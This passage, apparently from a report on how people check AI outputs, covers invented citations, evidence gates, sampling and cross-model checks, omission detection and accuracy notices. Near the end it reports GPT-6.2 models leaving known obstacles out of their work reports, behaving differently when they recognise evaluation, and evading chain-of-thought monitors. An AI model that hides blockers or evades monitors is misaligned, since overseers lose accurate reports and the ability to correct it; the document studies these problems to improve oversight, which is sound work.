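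Of the 4,841 papers GPTZero scanned, about 1.1% had at least one confirmed invented citation. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report at least two likely invented references in roughly 5% of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The figures come from different tools and definitions. People at GPTZero confirmed each citation in its count, while *Phantom References* counted likely cases and included real titles with substantially wrong author lists.

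Automated searches of this kind can produce false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved. The program that read the PDFs had joined identifiers to the text after them, removed the spaces from titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references, which made real references look invented. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. They used a conservative standard, so some of the other 434 may also have been invented, but rejecting all 464 automatically would have been a mistake.

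A lookup has to compare every field of a citation. In one confirmed example, the title and venue belonged to a real publication, but all the authors were wrong and no paper started on the stated page. A search for the title alone would have found a match.

It is unclear how common invented references are, but several counts suggest they are increasing. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most were from 2025, and half came from the most recent conference.

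People disagree about how much wrong references matter. NeurIPS argued in its statement that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the entry. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter academic norm, under which even one fabricated citation is in principle grounds for rejection, since references are supposed to show that authors read the work they cite. The NeurIPS explanation may account for a real title listed with the wrong authors, but a claim that rests on a nonexistent work is still unsupported. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to look at the sentence that uses the reference.

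Russinovich and colleagues looked up the references in one conference's papers for about four cents per paper, so there is little reason to have expert reviewers check whether a reference exists. Reviewers could instead check whether the reference supports the sentence that cites it, which the lookup cannot determine.

The catch rate also can't be calculated from these counts, because they cover only the errors that reviewers missed in accepted papers. A conference could estimate it better by scanning submissions before review and again after revision. Among accepted papers, the share of invented references removed between the two scans would set an upper limit on the share reviewers caught, since authors would have found some on their own. The reviewers' written comments would show which ones they had pointed out.

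### Making reviewers show their evidence too

Reviewers can also be required to give evidence, since they may wrongly reject a good output. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested a rule that lets a reviewer replace an answer only after proving that the answer breaks a requirement. The reviewers were two small language models, Qwen and Mistral, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

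In the main task, a reviewer saw a proposed choice among seven policies. The right choice was the policy that was best for everyone together among those that stayed within a limit protecting one party. The reviewer recorded the relevant figures and recommended a policy. Ali then applied two rules to the same reviews. The first, broad override, always put the recommendation into effect. The second, an evidence gate, did so only if a program confirmed from the task data that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not.

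With broad override, each model changed 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones. The gate preserved all 96 and kept every successful repair to proposals that broke the limit. It also blocked improvements to proposals that were allowed but not the best, although one model made only two of these improvements and the other only six.

That cost was much larger in another task, which involved choosing public projects within a budget:

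| Reviewer | Gain from the gate on correct proposals | Loss from the gate on allowed but inferior proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59.4 points | 51.0 points |
| Mistral | 40.6 points | 87.5 points |

The better rule therefore depends on how good the proposals are to begin with. If no proposal breaks a requirement, a share s of them is correct, and the gate gains G points on correct proposals and loses L on inferior ones, then the gate comes out ahead when

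s × G > (1 − s) × L

For the project task, this means more than 46% of proposals must be correct with Qwen as the reviewer, and more than 68% with Mistral. The case for the gate gets stronger as the first model improves.

Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate it if they could not verify the comparison. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Neither model ever used the option to escalate.

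People may need an evidence rule less than these models did, but they also reject correct outputs. The pathologists in Guo and colleagues' trial overruled 344 correct predictions and fixed 26 wrong ones. Requiring evidence might have prevented some of the 344 errors, but it could also have blocked some of the 26 corrections if the pathologist could see that a diagnosis was wrong but couldn't prove it. Ali's gate worked because a program could check each objection against exact figures. A program could also check an objection that a dose exceeds a stated maximum, but not a doctor's judgement that a letter misreads a patient's situation. In cases like that, an organisation could let reviewers hold back a draft without proof and require evidence only when they want to replace its answer with their own.

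## Coherence checks: comparing outputs with themselves, with each other and through a second model

Unlike evidence requirements, coherence checks can run without sources. Software can search a single text for contradictions, run the same question through one model several times, or use other models to answer the question or review the text. Most of these checks find an error only if it causes a disagreement.

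### Searching one text for contradictions

Software searches a text for contradictions by collecting the statements about the same thing, such as a dose or a date, and flagging any that cannot all be true. A person then has to decide which statement is wrong. A draft that gives the dose as 50 mg throughout passes this check even if the right dose is 5 mg.

People often give a model the whole text and ask for a review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested how well this works on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers and left the conflicting evidence in place. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still gave 2.25. Given a prompt for an ordinary review, two open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when the prompt also included instructions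 to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the figures against the text.

The two models did best on statistical claims contradicted by their own numbers, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. Pixtral-Large found about two thirds of these. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls when the table shows it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Newer models do much better on a similar task described below, but the gain from one added instruction suggests that a general request for a review does not reliably make a model compare one statement with another.

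Software can also look for contradictions by asking about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the check can detect an error without knowing the right answer. It misses a model that accepts only the false claim, because that model's answers are consistent. Among false claims that two models both accepted, the check exposed between 30% and 78%, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

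### Asking the same question several times

A sampling check puts the same question to a model K times, in separate sessions and with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Software then groups the answers that mean the same thing. The usual rule is that two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can judge. If the largest group contains n answers, then

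agreement = n / K

The agreement share ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Entropy takes this into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) applied this measure to groups of equivalent answers and called it semantic entropy. Its version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The version above uses only counts, so an organisation can calculate it from the text alone. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this count-based version cluster-assignment entropy.

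Suppose a clinic asks a model five times how long a patient should wait before repeating a test, and flags any question whose entropy is above 0.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| The five answers | Agreement | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five say four weeks | 1.0 | 0 | Passes |
| Four say four weeks, one says two | 0.8 | 0.50 | Flagged |
| Three say four weeks, two say two | 0.6 | 0.67 | Flagged |
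| Three say four weeks, one says two, one says six | 0.6 | 0.95 | Flagged |

In the second row, the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If four weeks is correct, the flag is a false alarm. If three weeks is correct, the clinic has caught an error, but the five identical answers in the first row are also wrong and pass with perfect scores.

Taking more samples helps expose an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all contain it 59% of the time, and 20 samples will all contain it 12% of the time. If the model gives that answer every time, more samples won't expose it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) accordingly presents its detector as a way to find confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong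 answers, and not every kind of hallucination.

Grouping can also go wrong. "Wait four weeks" and "wait four weeks and avoid ibuprofen" would fall into different groups because the first does not imply the second. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) points out that this rule can separate answers that agree on everything relevant, which would raise the entropy and cause false alarms. The problem is worse for a whole letter, since two drafts will nearly always differ in some detail. The clinic would have to break the letter into separate questions, and the check would then cover only the questions somebody thought to ask.

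### How often stable answers are wrong

High agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On the questions taken from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

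Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On the same questions, its error rate was 48% overall and 36% when agreement was high. The larger model was no more accurate, but it repeated its answers more often. Some of that repetition came from a preference for certain option positions. Ding found this by shuffling the options, which an organisation that uses sampling on multiple-choice questions can also do.

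GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the questions were deliberately hard, so a current model's routine answers will be wrong far less often. But stable errors, which a model repeats in every sample, may not become rarer as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples, while stable errors remain about as frequent or become more frequent.

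Suppose a model makes 50 errors, 30 unstable and 20 stable. A sampling check can catch only the unstable ones, so it catches at most 60% of the errors. If a better model makes 10 unstable errors and the same 20 stable ones, the check catches at most a third, and the 20 stable errors still get through.

### Deciding when to distrust a unanimous answer

Medical question-answering systems often stop searching once their answers agree. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied one that draws eight answers from a single model. It stops if the answers agree; otherwise it retrieves medical documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. From the second round on, its prompt also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which produces some of the agreement the system relies on.

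All eight of Qwen3-8B's first answers agreed on 746 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Whenever all eight answers agree, the agreement share is 1 and the entropy is 0, so neither measure can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

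Wang and colleagues therefore look at the reasons behind the answers. Their method, ProbeGuard, first checks whether the eight explanations support each other. It then searches for documents that favour a different answer, shows them to the model and counts how many of the eight answers stay the same. Across three sets of questions, this counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without showing it documents overturned none, so the effect came from the documents. Even with them, roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change.

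ProbeGuard combines the two signals into a score and withholds answers that score too low. To set the cut-off, Wang and colleagues use calibration questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, they count the errors among the answers that would go out, and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above a chosen limit α. They keep the cut-offs for which this is very unlikely, and use the one that lets the most answers through. The resulting guarantee is

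probability(error rate among released answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration sample was misleading. The guarantee covers the released answers as a group and says nothing about any single one. It also assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A hospital that calibrates on exam questions and then uses the system for frail patients with several illnesses has no guarantee. Even pooling the questions from two exam sets left the method unable to certify any answers.

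With α set at 15%, ProbeGuard released 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. This is a modest result, because the error rate was already below 15% without any filter. At those rates, given 1,000 unanimous answers with 134 errors, the system would release about 553 answers, 50 of them wrong, and send 447 to a clinician. The rule would hold back about 63% of the errors, but also about 42% of the correct answers. The clinician would have to find roughly 84 errors among the 447, and Wang and colleagues have not tested whether the retrieved documents help clinicians find them.

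With extra calibration questions, the method could also certify a stricter limit of 10%, but it then released only 21.9% of the unanimous answers. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and small models, so the figures may not carry over to free text.

### Asking other models

A second model might not share an error that the first model makes repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* notes that these repeated errors often differ between models, so its proposed detector uses a second model. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail together.

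In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A system that votes on the models' answers or picks one of them therefore cannot exceed 94.8% accuracy on this set. The average correlation between pairs of models would have predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%, so an organisation that tests models in pairs can underestimate how often all of them will fail. Some of the 17 failures could come from faulty reference answers, which would look the same in the data. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

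If models fail in different ways, their disagreement can still alert a reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Comparing answers would therefore reveal 40% of the joint failures on the first leaderboard and 58% on the second.

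Kohli's nine judges show how much work such an alarm creates. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, about the same as the best single judge. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. A person reviewing the other 681 items would have seen 251 of the 280 wrong majority verdicts, but also 430 correct ones. The remaining 29 wrong verdicts were unanimous, so they would not have been reviewed. Because so many of these items were debatable, an ordinary batch should produce fewer flags.

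Organisations often choose a checker from a different developer so that it will make different mistakes. For two models that wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, Gorbett and colleagues give the share that both accept as

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate brings it down to 6.3%.

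Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. In pairs from different families, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an organisation would gain more by measuring the pair it plans to use than by relying on who developed the models.

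### A second model as reviewer

A second-model check gives one model's finished text to another model and asks it to find mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

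Running the same models three times added nothing, but combining different models added a lot. This looks more encouraging than the results on shared errors, perhaps because the task is different. Models that answer the same question can make the same error because they have learned the same falsehood. When reviewing a long paper, a model may miss a mistake that it could identify if asked about it directly, and another model may happen to catch it.

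Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with those catches. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total. Some of these will be duplicates and some will point to real flaws in the original papers, but a person would have to read them to tell which are which. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors and the automated scoring.

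The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's preregistration details and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

A false positive can also lead a model to revise a correct answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and the original model could revise each rejected solution once.

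| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Correct after revision (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| A model from another family (gpt-oss-20b) | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| A much weaker model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 2 | 0 | 52 |

The model rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while the reviewer from another family rejected 2%. Self-review did little damage only because the model usually kept the answers it had wrongly rejected. It kept 15 of the 18 and replaced the other three with wrong answers.

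Self-review also found the most errors, so the better reviewer depends on what happens to rejected answers. If the model revises them automatically, the reviewer from another family looks better, although the difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance. If they go to a person who can solve the problems, self-review would send that person 41 of the 48 errors instead of 27, along with 17 more false alarms.

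Tanveer calls the experiment a pilot. It tested only one pair of model families, so the difference may come from these particular models rather than from self-review. About 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which lowered both of its rejection rates. The reviewers also received only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions.

### Why model reviewers miss omissions

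The errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions, which Fox and colleagues studied directly in clinical notes. They had model judges read the transcript of a consultation and separately score two versions of the note, one complete and one with a single planted error. They counted how often the flawed note got the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

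An omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript. A judge prompted only to say whether anything is missing has to work out what the note should contain and then detect that it is absent. Fox and colleagues tried rewording the prompt, running it eight times and optimising it with software. These changes mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes without making them much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones.

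Listing the expected facts first worked better. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that the note should contain, about 39 per consultation. Another step removes unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note. This replaces the general question of whether anything is missing with specific ones that a model can answer by searching the text, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin.

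Most of the improvement comes from judging each fact separately, not from the list itself. When Fox and colleagues gave the list to an ordinary judge that still returned one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.79. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the average verdict, so it is better to flag a note if any critical fact is absent. At the same rate of false alarms, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for a cut-off on the average.

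| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, with a flag for any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One longer prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method misses most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, it would flag 37 of them, along with about 56 complete notes. Its detection rate is close to that of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, though the tasks were different. All the methods did badly when a fact was missing from one section of the note but present in another, for example missing from the examination findings but included in the plan. The best one flagged only 4 of 57 such notes.

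The cut-offs also failed on real notes from commercial scribes, which are less complete than the test notes. The longer prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which a panel had found no error. After Fox and colleagues reset its cut-off, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of those without an error. A clinic would need to set the cut-off using its own notes.

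Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the method with separate steps themselves. They have published the test notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results. They also report that their method's average score is poor at detecting invented content (0.66, against 0.94 for the best ordinary judge), because adding a false statement does not remove any fact from the list. A clinic would therefore have to run both kinds of check.

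The method with separate steps costs 45 cents per note, compared with 5 cents for the longer prompt, and catches fewer omissions. But it identifies the fact it could not find, while the longer prompt returns only a score. On the real notes, it flagged 45 of the 87 with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it identified the same fact the panel had found missing. A clinician who receives that flag can look for one fact instead of rereading the whole note against the transcript.

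## Disclosure of system boundaries: telling the reviewer what the system cannot do

A clinician who learns that a note may be missing a particular fact can look for it. Boundary disclosure helps in the same way when a possible error comes from something outside the text, such as a file the software could not open or a guideline that changed after the model was trained. Reviewers cannot see these gaps in a fluent draft, but the people who run the system often know about them, and its logs may record them.

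### Five kinds of disclosure

Each kind of notice calls for a different action, and some call for action by managers more than by reviewers.

| Disclosure | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| General limits | Nobody has tested the system on children's doses, and its training data ends in January | Managers keep untested cases away from the system, and reviewers look up anything that may have changed |
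| Measured accuracy | In a test on this clinic's own messages, 4% of drafts were wrong | The organisation decides how many outputs to review and how much time to allow |
| Confidence in this answer | The system puts the chance that this diagnosis is right at 60% | The reviewer checks this output first or sends it to a colleague |
| Work not done or blocked | The software could not open the attached file | The reviewer opens the file or holds the draft back |
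| Machine authorship | A language model wrote this text | The reviewer makes the checks that machine text needs, such as looking up every source |

When a model should not handle a certain type of message, a routing rule that keeps those messages from it is more dependable than a notice on the clinician's screen, which appears only after the message has been sent to the model. A knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has no training data, is harder to turn into a rule because it is seldom clear from an answer which statements are out of date. In Biro and colleagues' study, one of the flawed drafts gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Showing the cutoff date on the screen would have helped only physicians who kept in mind that vaccination advice changes. Software could instead show the date next to statements about subjects listed as fast-changing, such as vaccines and drug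 recalls.

Measured accuracy is easy to confuse with confidence in a particular answer. A system that is right on 96% of cases does not necessarily have a 96% chance of being right on a given one, because its errors may cluster in rare or difficult cases. The average can help a manager plan the week's reviewing, but it is not a reason for the reviewer to accept a particular draft.

### From a standing disclaimer to a usable notice

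A standing disclaimer, such as a line under every draft warning that AI can make mistakes, is true but doesn't help reviewers choose what to check. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and all 1,000 carry the line, the error rate among drafts with the line is 5%, the same as the overall rate.

A notice that the attached file could not be opened appears on only a few drafts. If it appears on 40 of the 1,000 drafts, and 20 of those are wrong because the model did not have the file's contents, a clinician can find 20 of the 50 errors by opening 40 files. Without the notices, the clinician would have to open every attachment in the batch to find the same 20.

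A notice about the system's limits works only if it is true, applies to the case at hand, reaches the reviewer at the moment of decision and suggests an action the reviewer can take. The first condition failed in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, where participants had read that their system was 96% accurate, but this stopped being true during the experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues truthfully warned their programmers that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but they gave the same warning for every task, and most of the silent defects remained. Telling the programmers that no test included a refund would have given them an input to try.

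Whether reviewers learn of a limit in time, and whether they can act on it, depends on the software. A reviewer may not remember a limit described in a training course or manual when the draft arrives. If the clinician can't open the file either, the notice should come with a way to ask the patient for another copy. Otherwise, the clinician can only guess or give up.

Losses at each stage compound. If the software reports 80% of the files it failed to open, reviewers see 70% of those notices, and they open the file for 90% of the notices they see, they will open only about half of the files the software failed to open.

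Incomplete notices can also be worse than none. Once reviewers are used to seeing a notice when a file fails, they may take its absence to mean that the model read everything. If they then open only the files with notices, they will find more of the failed files only if the software reports a larger share of failures than the share of attachments they would have opened without notices. For example, reviewers who used to open half of all attachments would find fewer failed files with a system that reports 40% of them, even if every notice is correct.

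### Published accuracy figures

Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for its model GPT-6 Astra. The model's listed hallucination rate was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. and 2% at 5:20 p.m., after OpenAI had publicised the post. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, and four other metrics also changed. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be "our best estimate of available model performance".

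The revised figure may well be the better one, but a reviewer who relied on such a figure would have had reason to work quite differently in the evening than at lunchtime. In Lijo's main example, a reviewer who believes 4.2% of drafts are wrong spends about 8 minutes on each, and one who believes 2% are wrong spends about 4.3 minutes. If the true rate were 4.2%, a reviewer who believed it was 2% would miss about 18 errors per 1,000 drafts, compared with 8.5 for a reviewer who knew the true rate.

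Both percentages come from OpenAI's tests, so neither is the share of a clinic's letters that will be wrong. An accuracy notice is more useful if it gives the model version, the date, the kind of cases and who did the measuring. A clinic can produce its own accuracy figure by auditing a random sample of its drafts and correcting for errors the auditor misses.

### A trial of accuracy notices and traffic lights

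Qazi and colleagues had earlier measured how flawed advice from ChatGPT affected physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, they tested a remedy. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All the physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

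One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set expectations, and a numerical accuracy rating for the specific case, with a green, amber or red traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric.

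The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice on half the cases lowered the average score by 14 points. If flawed advice did as much harm in this trial, the signals recovered roughly half of the loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice, and several quite different effects would produce the same average:

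| Change where the advice was wrong | Change where the advice was right | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.2 points | −5 points | +7.6 | −3.7 |

In the last row, the signals make physicians doubt some good advice. That does little harm in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but the signals would lower the average score in a clinic where only 5% is wrong. In this case, they would do more good than harm only if at least a fifth of the advice were wrong. A hospital would need to know the two changes separately to tell which row describes its own case. It might still accept a small drop in the average score if the errors that the signals prevented were the dangerous ones.

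The physicians got both signals or neither, so the comparison also can't show which one helped. The benchmark notice seems less likely to have helped than the traffic light, which at least varied with the case. The notice described ChatGPT's ordinary performance, but the researchers had corrupted half of the recommendations these physicians saw, so a physician who relied on the notice would have trusted the advice too much.

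### When the traffic light is wrong

The light shows a person the result of a check by a second model, so it has the same weaknesses as other such checks. It can turn red on good advice or green on bad advice.

A wrong answer marked as reliable is dangerous because the reviewer may check it less carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) gives some evidence of this from an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from the AI. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. A reviewer can therefore do less checking and still not get the full benefit of the AI's answer.

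If s is the share of wrong outputs that get a red light, the reviewer's overall detection rate is

d = s × d(red) + (1 − s) × d(green)

where d(red) and d(green) are the shares of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies under each colour. Take a reviewer who finds 30% of errors with no light, 60% of those under a red light and 10% of those under a green one. If the light turns red for 70% of the wrong outputs, the overall rate rises to 45%. If it turns red for only 40% of them, the rate is 30%, and the reviewer is back where they started. With a worse light, they would catch fewer errors than with none.

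The light may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. The three models that rated the advice did not produce the errors that the researchers inserted, so they had a fair chance of detecting them. Kohli's nine judges and the other studies of correlated errors suggest that ChatGPT's natural mistakes are more likely to be ones that other models also make. The light is most likely to be green for those shared mistakes.

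Averaging the three ratings also hides disagreement between the models. Ratings of 90, 90 and 30 have the same average as three ratings of 70, but in the first case one model has flagged a possible problem. A physician would probably learn more from the reason for the low rating than from the colour that the average produces.

To measure the harm from a wrong signal, researchers could set the light's colour independently of whether the advice is correct, so that some wrong recommendations carry a green light and some correct ones a red light. Comparing physicians' accuracy across the four combinations would show how much it falls when the light is wrong, and a hospital could put those figures into the formula along with the light's error rate.

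### Expressed uncertainty and abstention

Many models express confidence in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". One reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, so a number is more precise. But the number also has to be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Calibration alone doesn't tell a reviewer which answers to check. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is as uninformative as a standing disclaimer. A letter with a hedge in every sentence has the same defect, since the reader can't tell which hedge matters. The reviewer needs confidence to be lower when the answer is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence was only a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

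Expressed doubt may also change nothing, as when Lijo's automated reviewer called a figure unverified and then checked nothing. Software can make the doubt lead to action, for example by holding a letter until someone has looked up the dose the model marked as uncertain.

Abstention goes further, because the model withholds its answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a person needs A minutes to answer a question and a wrong answer that escapes wastes E minutes, then the model should answer only when

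chance that the answer is right > 1 − A / E

If a person's answer takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes 600, the threshold is 98.3%, so a model that is 90% sure should leave the question to a person. Many AI tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the score, so a model tuned for a high score may answer far more often than a clinic would want.

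Ali's reviewers and Shi and colleagues' Gemini assistant rarely abstained when they should have. CORA was more selective, but it still got 12.5% of the study's questions wrong, even though each of those had passed its own test for sufficient evidence.

The number of abstentions is a poor measure of how well a model chooses which answers to withhold. If a model withholds 100 of 1,000 answers and 50 of the 1,000 would be wrong, random abstention would remove about 5 errors. Well-chosen abstention might remove 30, which would leave 20 errors among 900 answers. An organisation can check how well the model chooses by making it answer the withheld questions in a test and comparing the error rate among those answers with the rate among the rest. If the two rates are similar, the abstentions create extra work for people and prevent few errors.

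### Obstacles that the model left out of its report

Notices about blocked work seem easier to get right than notices about confidence, because a file either opened or did not. But the model often writes the report on its own work, and it may leave out what it couldn't do. For example, an agent totaling a company's March invoices might find one supplier's file missing, add up the others and present a complete-looking table. A reviewer who is told about the missing file can fetch it in a minute, but the omission is hard to find by reading the table alone.

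OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

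OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a name that suggests more than careless reporting. The card's summary, as reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles". If a model has a failure in its record and leaves it out, a better instruction about reporting can help, which fits the result in Codex. Better tools for detecting failures would be needed if the model had not noticed the missing file.

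An organisation that runs the same models in its own software can't assume it benefits from the Codex instructions. It would have to write similar instructions and test them by applying the planted-error method to disclosure. This means deliberately blocking tasks, for example by removing a needed file, and counting how often the final report mentions that the file is missing.

Such tests may give too favourable a result. According to the summary that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did, and a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it does in ordinary use. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. A second model that searches this reasoning for unreported obstacles may therefore miss some.

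The software around the model can produce the notice without relying on the model's account:

1. Before the run, a person or a rule lists the files, records and tests that the task requires.
2. During the run, the software logs every attempt to use them and whether it succeeded.
3. Afterwards, a program compares the list with the log.
4. The reviewer sees each failed or missing item above the output, with a link to the file or a button to repeat the step.
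5. The software holds the output until the reviewer has dealt with the item or recorded why it doesn't matter.

This procedure lets a simple program detect a missing disclosure by finding a mismatch, but it covers only what somebody put on the list and what the log can record. A log can show that the model opened a 40-page contract, but not that it overlooked a clause on page 31. It also can't show whether a test that ran examined the right thing. To catch such problems, the reviewer still has to rely on the model's report or check the work themselves.

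### How the label "AI" changes what experts correct

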